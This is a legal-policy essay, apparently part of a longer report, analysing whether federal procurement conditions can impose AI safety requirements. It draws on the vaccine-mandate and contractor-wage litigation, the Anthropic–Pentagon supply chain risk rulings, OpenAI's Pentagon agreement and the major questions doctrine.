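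A year later a new panel of Judges Siler, McKeague and Larsen unanimously reached the same result. It held that the Act is about making the government's own purchasing system efficient, so it does not cover a rule that "simply makes contractors more efficient" (quoted in Morrison Foerster 2023). On this reading, OMB's calculations about sick leave did not matter, even if they were correct. The panel then narrowed the injunction, which had protected every contractor in the three states. According to the ABA Journal's *6th Circuit bans enforcement of Biden’s vaccine mandate for federal contractors*, it now covered only the states themselves and two Ohio sheriff's offices.

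All three courts found that the challengers would suffer irreparable harm, largely because they could not recover the cost of complying if they later won. Engelhardt calculated that if even 1% of Louisiana's state employees left because of the mandate, the state would lose nearly 700 people. An AI developer could probably make a similar argument about the cost of new safety tests, so a court might block a legally doubtful clause before it took effect.

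These rulings support the second view to different degrees. Grant and the 2023 Sixth Circuit panel relied mainly on the wording of the Procurement Act, so their reasoning would not undermine a condition based on a more specific statute. Only the Fifth Circuit based its decision mainly on the major questions doctrine.

### The replies

The judges who would have upheld the mandate made two main arguments against using the doctrine. The first was that Congress had given this power to the President himself. Judge Bennett, writing for a unanimous Ninth Circuit panel, held that the doctrine does not apply to presidential action. He reasoned that it grew out of suspicion of agencies that claim sweeping new powers under old statutes, and that the President answers to voters in a way that agencies do not. Engelhardt had already rejected this argument. He saw no reason to treat a power given to the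 President differently from one given to an agency, because the Constitution makes one President responsible for the whole executive branch.

Engelhardt's argument is stronger. Biden announced the vaccination plan himself, but the task force and OMB decided what contractors had to do. And if the doctrine is a way to determine what power Congress meant to delegate, the President's accountability to voters does not settle that. Anderson, who dissented in the Georgia case, described the doctrine in similar terms and assumed for the sake of argument that it applied. He thought the mandate satisfied it because Congress had deliberately given the President broad discretion to pursue a broad goal.

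The other argument was that the government was acting as a buyer. Anderson wrote that anyone who hires a contractor expects to specify the work and set reasonable qualifications for the people who do it. He added that Congress cannot list every qualification in advance. He accepted that a contract term becomes regulation when it targets conduct unrelated to the work, but he thought this mandate was related to the work because it covered only people who worked on federal contracts and colleagues who might infect them.

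Bennett agreed that the connection to the purchase matters most. Contractors employ so much of the workforce that nearly any purchasing policy will have wide effects, so the number of people covered cannot show that a policy is regulation. Testing for that connection is more workable than Engelhardt's emphasis on scale. The government would have considerable freedom over the AI models it buys, but it would still need a reason to set terms for models it does not buy.

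Judge Graves, who dissented from the Fifth Circuit's ruling, suggested a different way to limit the President. He argued that a condition is more likely to be lawful if it is mainstream in American business, and roughly 40% of employers had some kind of vaccine requirement. He added that extreme conditions would drive contractors away or provoke Congress. Engelhardt answered that the government is not an ordinary customer whom the market can restrain, and that it had produced no example of a private company writing a vaccination requirement into contracts with its suppliers. Graves's approach would rule out the strangest hypothetical conditions, but it would mostly protect conditions that many companies already meet.

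The two sides also disagreed about history. Bennett listed earlier orders that had used federal contracts to fight discrimination, hold down wages and prices, check workers' immigration status and provide paid sick leave. By 2002, several courts had read the President's power under the Procurement Act broadly. Congress re-enacted the Act that year and said it was making no substantive change, which Bennett took as approval of the broad reading. Grant did not think those courts had agreed clearly enough for Congress to have adopted their view. She also noted that the orders against discrimination had long rested on a mix of legal sources, while the government defended the mandate under the Procurement Act alone.

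Graves disputed that the mandate was unusual because it affected workers as well as employers. He pointed out that a worker who failed the check under the immigration order could also lose their job. The comparison is fair for employment, but it does not answer the objection that vaccination is a medical decision with effects outside work.

The Ninth Circuit then held that the mandate satisfied either a strict or a lenient version of the nexus test, because fewer absences would make federal contracts cheaper and more efficient. Bennett interpreted the "system" in the Act to include how contractors carry out their work, so he rejected the Sixth Circuit's distinction between the government's efficiency and the contractor's. He also accepted that the pandemic justified OMB in skipping the normal comment period, and held that the task force did not need one because its guidance had no legal force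 without OMB's approval. The panel dissolved a permanent injunction that had blocked the mandate in contracts performed mainly in Arizona or involving a party based there.

Bennett was least persuasive on where the President's power ends. He left the hypotheticals about diet and exercise to a future court. The limit he identified was that the President must consider a policy necessary for an economical and efficient system. That depends largely on the President's own judgement, so it does little to answer Engelhardt's objection.

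### How the litigation ended

President Biden rescinded Executive Order 14042 on 9 May 2023, less than three weeks after the Ninth Circuit's ruling and before that ruling had formally taken effect. A Ninth Circuit judge then called for a vote on rehearing the case before a larger panel. While that question was pending, the Supreme Court threw out the judgments in three other vaccine-mandate cases because there was no longer a live dispute. On 28 December 2023, the Ninth Circuit vacated its April opinion in *Mayes v. Biden* for the same reason and dismissed the appeal.

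The only appeals court decision in the mandate's favour therefore no longer counts as precedent. It was also the only one of the four decisions to review a permanent injunction. The other three courts had to decide only whether the challengers were likely to win, although the Fifth Circuit went further and called the order unlawful. The Supreme Court never ruled on the mandate.

Three of the four courts ruled against the mandate, but the judges were more evenly divided. Of the twelve judges on the four panels, seven voted against the mandate and five thought it was lawful.

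The law therefore varies by region, and the same AI clause could face a different test depending on where a developer sued. *Kahn* is still a precedent in the D.C. Circuit, where challengers can often sue federal agencies. The question is open again in the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have their headquarters. The Fifth Circuit's decision still stands, and the Fifth Circuit (2025) cited it in a case about the minimum wage for contractors.

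### How the mandate differed from the CMS rule

| | CMS rule | Contractor mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the statute | The health secretary may set requirements he finds necessary for patients' "health and safety" | The President may set policies he considers necessary to carry out a purchasing law |
| Past practice | Many earlier conditions on infection control and staff | Earlier orders on discrimination, wages, immigration checks and sick leave, but none on vaccination |
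| Link to the funded activity | Infected staff could infect the patients whose care the government paid for | Infected staff could miss work, which could raise the government's costs |
| Who issued it | CMS, under powers given to the health secretary | The President, with terms written by a task force and approved by OMB |

The two statutes grant discretion in similar words. The health secretary may act on what he "finds necessary" and the President on what he "considers necessary", and the Ninth Circuit relied on this similarity when it upheld the contractor mandate. The amount of discretion therefore cannot explain why the Supreme Court let the health secretary's measure take effect while most appeals courts rejected the President's. The subject of the discretion explains the results better. Vaccination directly protects patients' health, which Congress had told the health secretary to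 do, but it helps only as a side effect with running an efficient purchasing system, which was the President's task.

Past practice also gave the contractor mandate less support than the CMS rule. In *Biden v. Missouri* the majority could list many health-related funding conditions that nobody disputed. The government's nearest example for the contractor mandate was President Barack Obama's 2015 order on paid sick leave, which no one had challenged in court. The Fifth Circuit drew this contrast explicitly. The Supreme Court had described the CMS rule as straightforward and predictable, and the Fifth Circuit said that the contractor mandate, as a use of the purchasing power, was neither.

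A condition imposed under purchasing law can also be easier to defend if presidents have long used that law in similar ways. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Wins 11th Cir. Case Defending Biden Project Labor Rule* reports that in 2026 the Eleventh Circuit refused to block a rule requiring contractors to sign agreements with unions. The majority noted that several presidents had used the same authorities to promote their policies on such agreements. Early AI safety conditions would therefore be easier to defend if they resembled something agencies already require, such as security or performance testing.

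The contractor mandate was less directly linked to the funded activity, because a worker's illness cost the government money only if the employer passed the cost on. Anderson thought even this link was closer than the one between union notices and productivity that the D.C. Circuit had accepted. He was probably right, but the comparison mainly shows how weak a link the nexus test allows. An agency that required safety tests for a model it planned to use could show a much more direct link, because a model that fails can disrupt the agency's own work.

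The difference in who issued the two measures is the hardest to assess. If Bennett was right that the major questions doctrine does not apply to the President, the contractor mandate should have been safer than the CMS measure. In practice, the President's involvement gave it little protection. CMS was using a power Congress had given the health department for the programmes it ran, while the President had to base a health measure on a law about purchasing. An executive order on AI contracts would avoid the doctrine only in a court that accepted Bennett's argument, which no court has had to follow since December 2023.

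## The view that contract terms are a poor substitute for public law

People who hold the first two views disagree about whether courts would uphold conditions on federal money. The third view is that even a valid contract term is a weak way to govern AI. Jessica Tillipman, the procurement scholar who described the government's purchasing routes, argues for this view in detail in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026). She published it on 10 March, eleven days after the Department of Defense (which the administration now calls the Department of War) broke with Anthropic over a contract term. That dispute has since led to two court rulings and is the best test of her argument so far.

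### The case against "regulation by contract"

Tillipman argues that agreements between the government and individual companies increasingly set the rules for military AI, in place of statutes and regulations. She grants that this "regulation by contract" is flexible but finds it inadequate for questions as serious as domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and the oversight of intelligence agencies.

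A contract binds only the parties that sign it. If one developer's agreement rules out a kind of surveillance, the government can still use a competitor's model for the same purpose, whereas a statute would bind the government whichever model it used. The parties also negotiate in private and might not publish the text, so outsiders cannot examine the terms beforehand. The parties can later rewrite those terms without a vote or a hearing. The supplier can usually act only after the government has broken a term.

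These objections apply most strongly to agreements that a company negotiates individually. By contrast, the administration published the clause behind the contractor mandate and meant it for a large share of federal suppliers. An amendment also normally needs both sides' consent, so a developer does not have to accept every change the government wants. But the two sides do not have equal power once the contract is running.

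### What each side can do when the other breaks the terms

The government can end a standard contract for its own convenience, even if the supplier has done nothing wrong. It can also order changes to the work. The Contract Disputes Act gives the supplier some protection by letting it bring formal claims, but the supplier typically has to keep performing during the dispute, and if it wins, it usually gets money.

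If an agency used a model to search Americans' private messages and the developer believed the contract prohibited this, the developer would probably have to keep supplying the model, file a claim and wait months or years for a decision. Any payment it then received would not undo the surveillance.

The Contract Disputes Act does not cover other transaction agreements. The two sides can copy the Act's procedures into such an agreement or write their own, so a developer with a strong bargaining position might win the right to suspend its service. A developer that could not negotiate this right would have little to rely on. If an integrator supplies the model, the developer's rights may depend on its commercial agreement with the integrator. Palantir, for example, provides Claude, Anthropic's family of models, on classified networks as part of its Maven Smart System.

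A developer could also try to end the contract, but it would have to withdraw the technology entirely, and could do so only after the disputed use had happened. The government might also block the withdrawal. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that commanders had come to depend on Claude and that the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready.

### How the Anthropic dispute developed

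American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) details this history. The Pentagon granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, which Tillipman identifies as an other transaction agreement for prototypes.

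Anthropic had loosened its usage policy for military customers, allowing them, for example, to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. But the policy always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose and attack a target without a human decision. These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means to enforce the policy. This makes Tillipman's problem worse, since a supplier cannot even complain about a breach it does not know about.

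In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law does not address.

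On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the Pentagon's position general policy. In a memo on AI strategy, he told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. He also told them to use models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Tillipman thinks the second instruction covers technical safeguards inside a model as well as contract terms.

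A military operation in the same month added to the distrust. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in the operation. Media reports in the court record linked the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Before the Pentagon took any action against the company, Amodei confirmed that Anthropic did not object to that use.

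Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's wording. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it working with the Pentagon or any other agency. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. It is hard to see why the government would compel a company to supply a product that it considered too dangerous to use.

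Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to the military. He made the designation formal on 3 March under two statutes.

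Negotiations continued even then. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal notice, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft and wrote that the two sides were "very close". The same week, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's announcement. They had negotiated it in a few days, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later acknowledged that it was "rushed". OpenAI published some of the wording but not the full text, and did not say what kind of contract it was, so outsiders could not tell which remedies applied.

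The published wording of OpenAI's agreement allowed "any lawful use" and dealt with surveillance and autonomous weapons by referring to existing laws and Pentagon policies. OpenAI said the agreement applied those laws and policies "as they exist today", which would protect it against later changes to them. Tillipman replies that outsiders cannot judge how this would work without seeing the rest of the text.

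Users then boycotted OpenAI, and hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position. By 2 March Altman had announced amendments. The main one bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using OpenAI's system for domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also said that defence intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement to use its services.

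Tillipman finds two weaknesses in the amendment. The first is that it begins with "consistent with applicable laws", which may mean that it prohibits only what the law already does. If so, the Pentagon would usually be the first to decide what the law allows, and OpenAI could challenge its interpretation only later. The second is the word "intentionally". An analyst might ask for a summary of foreign communications and receive information about named Americans as a by-product, and the Pentagon could argue that this surveillance was not intentional. Defining "domestic surveillance" to include such by-products would fix much of this problem.

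Anthropic and OpenAI wanted similar limits but differed over who would interpret them. Anthropic wanted explicit prohibitions it could enforce itself, while OpenAI accepted limits that depend largely on the government's reading of the law.

The amendment also complicates Tillipman's argument, because it shows that public pressure can improve a contract within days, far faster than Congress could pass a law. But the improvement came from a boycott and an announcement on social media, and a quieter negotiation could later reverse it.

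### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon argues that the military cannot depend on a supplier that might restrict lawful operations. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military decisions, which he believes belong to the President and the American people.

Michael gave more detailed reasons in a four-page memo of 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be relying on a "black box" controlled by a hostile company. He also wrote that Anthropic had asked for a role in approving operations. In a later declaration to the court, he explained that he was referring to a meeting on 4 December 2025, at which Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its prohibitions. The question about the overseas operation made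 him doubt whether Claude would keep working when the military needed it.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, filed a brief for the government and made a similar argument without accusing Anthropic of hostility. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier of a critical system creates "operational uncertainty" if it keeps control over lawful military uses.

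This argument is serious because a commander cannot sensibly call a software company during an attack, and voters cannot remove a company's chief executive as they can a President. Tillipman agrees that AI companies should not settle these questions, but she wants Congress and the courts to do so. She objects that under "any lawful use" the Pentagon itself decides what is lawful.

The argument is a better reason to choose another supplier than to designate Anthropic a security risk. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that, at the appeal hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer said the government could simply not buy Claude if it did not meet the government's needs. But other contractors had also built Claude into products they supplied to the Pentagon, so the Pentagon could not have removed the model completely by ending its own contracts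 with Anthropic.

### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because challenges under the two statutes go to different courts. The wording of the statutes mattered a great deal.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 law on Pentagon technology purchases | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who may pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
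| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit only |
| Result | Court set the designation aside, 27 August 2026 | Court upheld the designation 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the company did not meet the 2010 law's definition of a supply chain risk. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions had described such a risk as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements". The law also gave Hegseth no power to make contractors stop all business with Anthropic or to exclude it from other agencies.

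Lin found little evidence of a security risk. Michael's memo contained the government's entire rationale. Anthropic had presented uncontradicted evidence that it could not access, change or shut down a model after the Pentagon had deployed it. By the end of the case, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, leaving only the claim that it could not trust Anthropic. The record did not show which milder measures the Pentagon had considered, although the law requires the secretary to find that none is reasonably available.

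Lin also held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, violating the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair hearing beforehand. Michael had complained that Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin said the continuing negotiations, and later talks about using Anthropic's new Mythos model, suggested that officials did not really fear sabotage. She stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

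The other ruling was the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). In April the court refused to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed what it called a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a conflict. In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the designation.

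Katsas read the 2018 law broadly. He took "manipulate" to mean arranging, operating or controlling a product skilfully, and "deny" to mean declining to allow a function. On his reading, neither required a bad motive. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. Lin had discussed one such case, involving the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Bot Mutiny quotes Katsas's conclusion that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

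He was not persuaded by the argument that Anthropic cannot access a deployed model, because the Pentagon will need new versions and Anthropic shapes each one through training. On milder measures, he accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" rather than examine every contractor's use of Claude. He held that any failure to give advance notice was harmless, because Anthropic had responded to the government's evidence afterwards and Hegseth had refused to reconsider.

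Katsas also rejected the First Amendment claim. He agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the advocacy had not caused the designation. He wrote that Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon had given it a large agreement and tried to expand the relationship. The Pentagon acted only after Amodei refused the contract term (reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026).

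Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the statute alone. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that Congress meant subversive acts carried out by deception, not a contractor openly enforcing restrictions in its own contract. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to agree to the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation.

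Each side can find support in the text. In 2018 Congress wrote "any person" where the older law had "an adversary", which supports Katsas's reading of who can pose a risk. The phrase "extract data" also does not necessarily imply malice. But his definition covers much of normal AI development, since every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. The main remaining limit is that the secretary must find an exclusion necessary for national security, and the D.C. Circuit deferred considerably to Hegseth's finding.

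The two rulings conflict on free speech but are compatible on the statutes, where Katsas said he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. Katsas's timeline is good evidence that the refusal triggered the break, but Michael's complaint about the press makes it harder to say that speech played no part. The continued negotiations are less damaging to the government than Lin suggests, because if the risk lay in the restrictions, an agreement to remove them would have removed the risk.

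On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon's contractors cannot use Claude in their work for the department. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reported that lawyers at the firm Blank Rome have advised contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products altogether.

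### How supporters of contract conditions can reply

OpenAI offers one reply in defending its agreement. It relies mainly on technical controls around the model, which it calls its "safety stack". It runs the model only in the cloud, controls access to it, involves staff with security clearances, and can update classifiers, which are programs that detect prohibited uses. These controls could stop misuse as it happens, which a claim for money cannot do. Tillipman agrees that they may be the most meaningful protection in the agreement.

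She doubts that they would survive a serious disagreement, because it is unclear which would prevail if the safety stack blocked a use the contract permitted. Altman told employees that they do not get to make operational decisions. He hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough to persuade the government to tolerate the safety stack, and predicted that at least one competitor, probably xAI, would offer to do whatever the government wanted.

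The D.C. Circuit's ruling, which came six months after Tillipman wrote, weakens this reply. A control that blocks a use the Pentagon wants looks much like what Katsas called manipulation, so a developer that can enforce its limits may face a greater risk of exclusion than one that only writes them down. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis from a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns that the ruling could turn the 2018 law into a way to coerce suppliers.

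Another reply is that contract terms can fill a gap until the law is updated. ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties groups, argued in a brief supporting Anthropic that existing law is inadequate for AI surveillance. If they are right, a rule that permits every lawful use permits some harmful ones, and a supplier's restriction may be the only limit available. Tillipman could agree and still say that a restriction the government can refuse is a poor long-term solution. Brundage and colleagues, who proposed audits as a condition of purchase, also described purchasing rules as a starting point.

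Tillipman's argument about remedies also depends on who wants the safeguard. In the Pentagon dispute, a supplier was trying to hold the government to a limit, and the government had most of the power. If an agency required a developer to test its models, the government would be enforcing the term. It could end the contract or choose another supplier next time, so its greater power would favour safety, provided the agency wanted to enforce the term. That power would help less if the agency depended on the model, because a threat to stop buying is not credible when no replacement is ready.

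### A buyer can ask for fewer safeguards

An agency's purchasing power does not necessarily favour safety. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic while the two prohibitions were in force. Within months it was demanding that they be removed, and Hegseth issued a memo making that demand general policy. By March 2026, Tillipman notes, GSA had drafted a clause for civilian agencies that would bar AI systems from refusing requests on the basis of a supplier's own policies.

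A later administration could reverse these policies or replace a safety requirement just as quickly. President Biden created the contractor mandate by executive order and ended it the same way. Congress can also weaken safeguards, but only by passing a law, and a safety statute would bind later Presidents until Congress repealed it.

The law may even make it easier for the government to require fewer safeguards than more. "Any lawful use" is a product condition, since it concerns what the government may do with the model it buys. Many safety measures that researchers want, such as audits of a developer's internal models, would be company-wide conditions, which are harder to defend in court.

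## Which statutes could support an AI safety condition

The CMS rule rested on a statute that gave an official power to protect the "health and safety" of patients. None of the statutes an administration would probably use for AI gives an official similar power over the safety of AI models. Several give part of that power, but how much depends largely on how courts now read the Procurement Act and whether the major questions doctrine applies to the President.

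### The Procurement Act after the vaccine cases

The next test of the Act was a dispute over the minimum wage for federal contractors. In April 2021, President Biden signed Executive Order 14026, which raised that minimum to $15 an hour. He relied on section 121(a), which contains the President's power, and section 101, which states the Act's purpose, as he later did for the contractor mandate. President Obama had set a contractor minimum of $10.10 in 2014. President Trump had exempted seasonal outdoor recreation in 2018 but otherwise left that minimum in place. The Labor Department estimated that the new order would cost contractors $1.7 billion a year. It expected savings from higher productivity and lower staff turnover but did not quantify them.

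One challenger, Duke Bradford, runs a rafting company in Colorado that takes customers onto federal land under government permits. The government buys nothing from him, so he argued that a purchasing law could not set his guides' wages. The Tenth Circuit rejected this argument in *Bradford v. U.S. Department of Labor* (2024). Chief Judge Holmes pointed out that the Act covers "supplying" services as well as procuring them, and does not specify who must receive them. He then applied the lenient nexus test from *Kahn* and found that more productive workers and better work were a sufficient link to economy and efficiency, even if the wage order raised the government's costs.

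Holmes gave four reasons for not applying the major questions doctrine. The Act's wording was broad rather than obscure, the government was managing its own business rather than regulating, three presidents had set contractor wages, and the Labor Department had expertise in wages. The first reason would support any order under the Act, including one on AI. The reasons about history and expertise would support an AI order less, because the Act has no comparable record on AI safety and few purchasing officials know how to test a model for dangerous capabilities.

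Holmes also adopted Judge Anderson's limit from the Georgia case, that a contract term can become regulation if it governs unrelated conduct. The wage rule stayed within that limit because it covered only employees who worked on or in connection with federal contracts. Even this favourable precedent therefore supports a condition on a product better than one on the whole company.

The Ninth Circuit's *State of Nebraska v. Su* (2024) reached the opposite result on the same order. The court had vacated its earlier ruling for the contractor mandate, and Judge Ryan Nelson, writing for a 2–1 majority, was not persuaded by that ruling's reasoning. Like Judge Grant, he held that a statement of purpose gives the President no power. The President can only carry out the Act's working provisions, and none of them authorised a minimum wage. Nelson observed that Congress had given agencies specific instructions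 to economise, such as keeping their furniture when they move offices unless replacing it would be cheaper. Those instructions would be unnecessary if the purpose clause already authorised every economical measure.

Nelson's majority nevertheless agreed with the Tenth Circuit that the wage order did not raise a major question, because it did not transform the President's authority. For a contract clause of ordinary size, the text of the Procurement Act may therefore be a bigger obstacle than the major questions doctrine. Wage orders from three presidents helped keep the doctrine out of the case, but the majority did not accept them as a substitute for authority in the text.

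The Fifth Circuit's *State of Texas v. Trump* (2025) upheld the wage order, although the same court had ruled against the contractor mandate. Judge Ramirez answered Nelson's argument from the text. The President may carry out "this subtitle", and Congress had expressly listed the purpose clause as part of the subtitle. She drew two requirements from section 121(a):

- The President must believe that the policy is necessary to carry out at least one provision of the subtitle.
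- The policy must in fact be consistent with the subtitle, which is a question for the court.

Under this reading, the President's belief about necessity is almost impossible to challenge, so the outcome depends almost entirely on consistency. The panel sent the question of whether the major questions doctrine applied back to the trial court without deciding it, according to Law360's *5th Circuit* (2025).

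The Texas ruling lasted less than two months. *5th Circ. Nixes Fed Contractor Wage Decision After Trump EO* (Spezzamonte, 2025) reported that President Trump cancelled the wage increase in March 2025 and that the panel withdrew its decision two weeks later. The panel also vacated the trial court's judgment because the dispute was moot, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Texas v. Biden* page. In the Nebraska case, the Justice Department had asked the full Ninth Circuit for a rehearing, a request that was pending in February 2025, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Fifth Circuit Adds New Wrinkle to Ongoing Fight* (2025). It is unclear how much of the Nebraska opinion remained good law after the wage order ended.

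The Tenth Circuit's ruling is more secure because the Supreme Court declined to review it on 13 January 2025, but the refusal did not endorse it. The Pacific Legal Foundation (2024), which represented Bradford, wrote in its request for review that the government conceded a conflict with the Ninth and Sixth Circuits. An administration drafting an AI order would still not know which reading the Supreme Court prefers.

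### What the tariff ruling means for presidential orders

On 20 February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the President could not impose tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets him "regulate" imports after declaring an emergency. The government had collected more than $200 billion from the tariffs, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026). The ruling matters for contract conditions because Judge Bennett had upheld the contractor mandate partly on the ground that the major questions doctrine does not apply to presidents.

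Chief Justice Roberts applied the doctrine to the President directly, but only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part of his opinion. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought ordinary methods of interpretation were enough to reject the tariffs. The Court therefore has no majority holding on whether the doctrine applies to the President.

The dissenters did not support Bennett's argument, however. According to Gorsuch, Justice Kavanaugh's dissent, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, accepted that the President needed clear authority for a power this large. It argued that IEEPA gave him that authority or, alternatively, that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs. Six justices thus appear willing to apply the doctrine to a President in a domestic case. Nelson had taken the same view in a separate opinion in the Nebraska case. A government lawyer defending an AI purchasing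 order should not count on the President being exempt from the doctrine.

Roberts doubted that IEEPA authorized tariffs because no President had used it to impose them in its half-century of existence, the economic stakes were enormous, and Congress had always delegated tariff powers explicitly and with limits. He also rejected an exception for emergency laws, so declaring an AI emergency would not by itself excuse a President from finding clear authority.

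Another part of the opinion, which had six votes, is more useful to the government. In it, Roberts explained why the Court had allowed a President to charge licence fees on imports under a 1962 trade law. One reason was that the law let the President take such action "as he deems necessary", which Roberts called sweeping language that IEEPA lacked. The Procurement Act's "considers necessary" is nearly identical. But the 1962 law also mentioned import duties in a neighbouring provision, whereas the Procurement Act does not mention AI safety, so the government would still have to show that the President's discretion under the Act covers it.

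Roberts added that the doctrine has particular force when a President claims Congress's power of the purse. A challenger might argue that contract conditions also use public money for purposes Congress did not choose. This argument seems weaker for contract conditions than for tariffs, because the conditions raise no revenue and apply to spending Congress has approved.

The justices also disagree about what the major questions doctrine is. Barrett treats it as common sense about how people give instructions. Her example is a parent who hands a babysitter a credit card and asks her to make sure the children have fun, and the babysitter takes them to an amusement park for two days. Gorsuch thinks the babysitter has gone too far only because people who act for others need clear permission for extraordinary steps. The two accounts would probably give the same result for AI. A purchaser would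 be expected to test a model before buying it, but would need clearer permission to supervise everything the seller develops.

Two other positions could favour the government. Gorsuch wrote that the doctrine does not apply when the President uses only his own constitutional powers, and may have less force when those powers overlap with Congress's, as they do in military matters. This might help an order on AI in weapons but would not help one on office software. Thomas, dissenting separately, would let Congress delegate most powers that do not involve taking away life, liberty or property, and he classes importing as a privilege. A federal contract looks like a privilege too, but Thomas voted against the CMS rule, which was also a condition on a benefit.

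Commentators disagree about how much of the major questions doctrine remains after *Learning Resources*. The Regulatory Review calls it "more tenuous." Del Terzo (2026), in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, thinks the decision could reshape delegated power well beyond trade, but considers the doctrine's future unsettled. The Federalist Society's panel notice, *Major Questions Doctrine from West Virginia v. EPA to Learning Resources*, raises the question of whether the doctrine now covers all delegated power or only core powers of Congress such as taxation. If it covers only core powers, it would not apply to most purchasing conditions.

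### What *Loper Bright* changed for agencies

An agency that sets a condition without an order from the President faces a different problem, because courts no longer have to accept its reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The *Chevron* decision of 1984 required them to, but *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended that rule. Courts now interpret statutes independently, as the case summaries by PolicyRisk note. Congress wrote most of the relevant statutes before large language models existed, so an agency can't defend an AI condition just by showing that old wording might reasonably cover the new technology.

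*Loper Bright* did less to weaken statutes that expressly give an official discretion. Under those statutes, a court decides the limits of the discretion, then checks whether the agency made a reasoned choice within them. The Medicare wording gives the secretary this kind of discretion by letting him act on what he "finds necessary", and the majority in *Biden v. Missouri* did not rely on *Chevron*. A court would still give considerable respect to an AI condition based on similar wording.

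### The candidate statutes

Along with laws that directly concern technology or the President, the table includes the general purchasing statute that Grant used against the contractor mandate. That statute may be the best existing support for a product condition.

| Statute | Operative words | What it could support | What it would not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement Act, 40 U.S.C. 121(a) | The President may set policies he "considers necessary to carry out this subtitle" | Testing of purchased models, most securely where courts use the nexus test | Control over models unrelated to a federal purchase |
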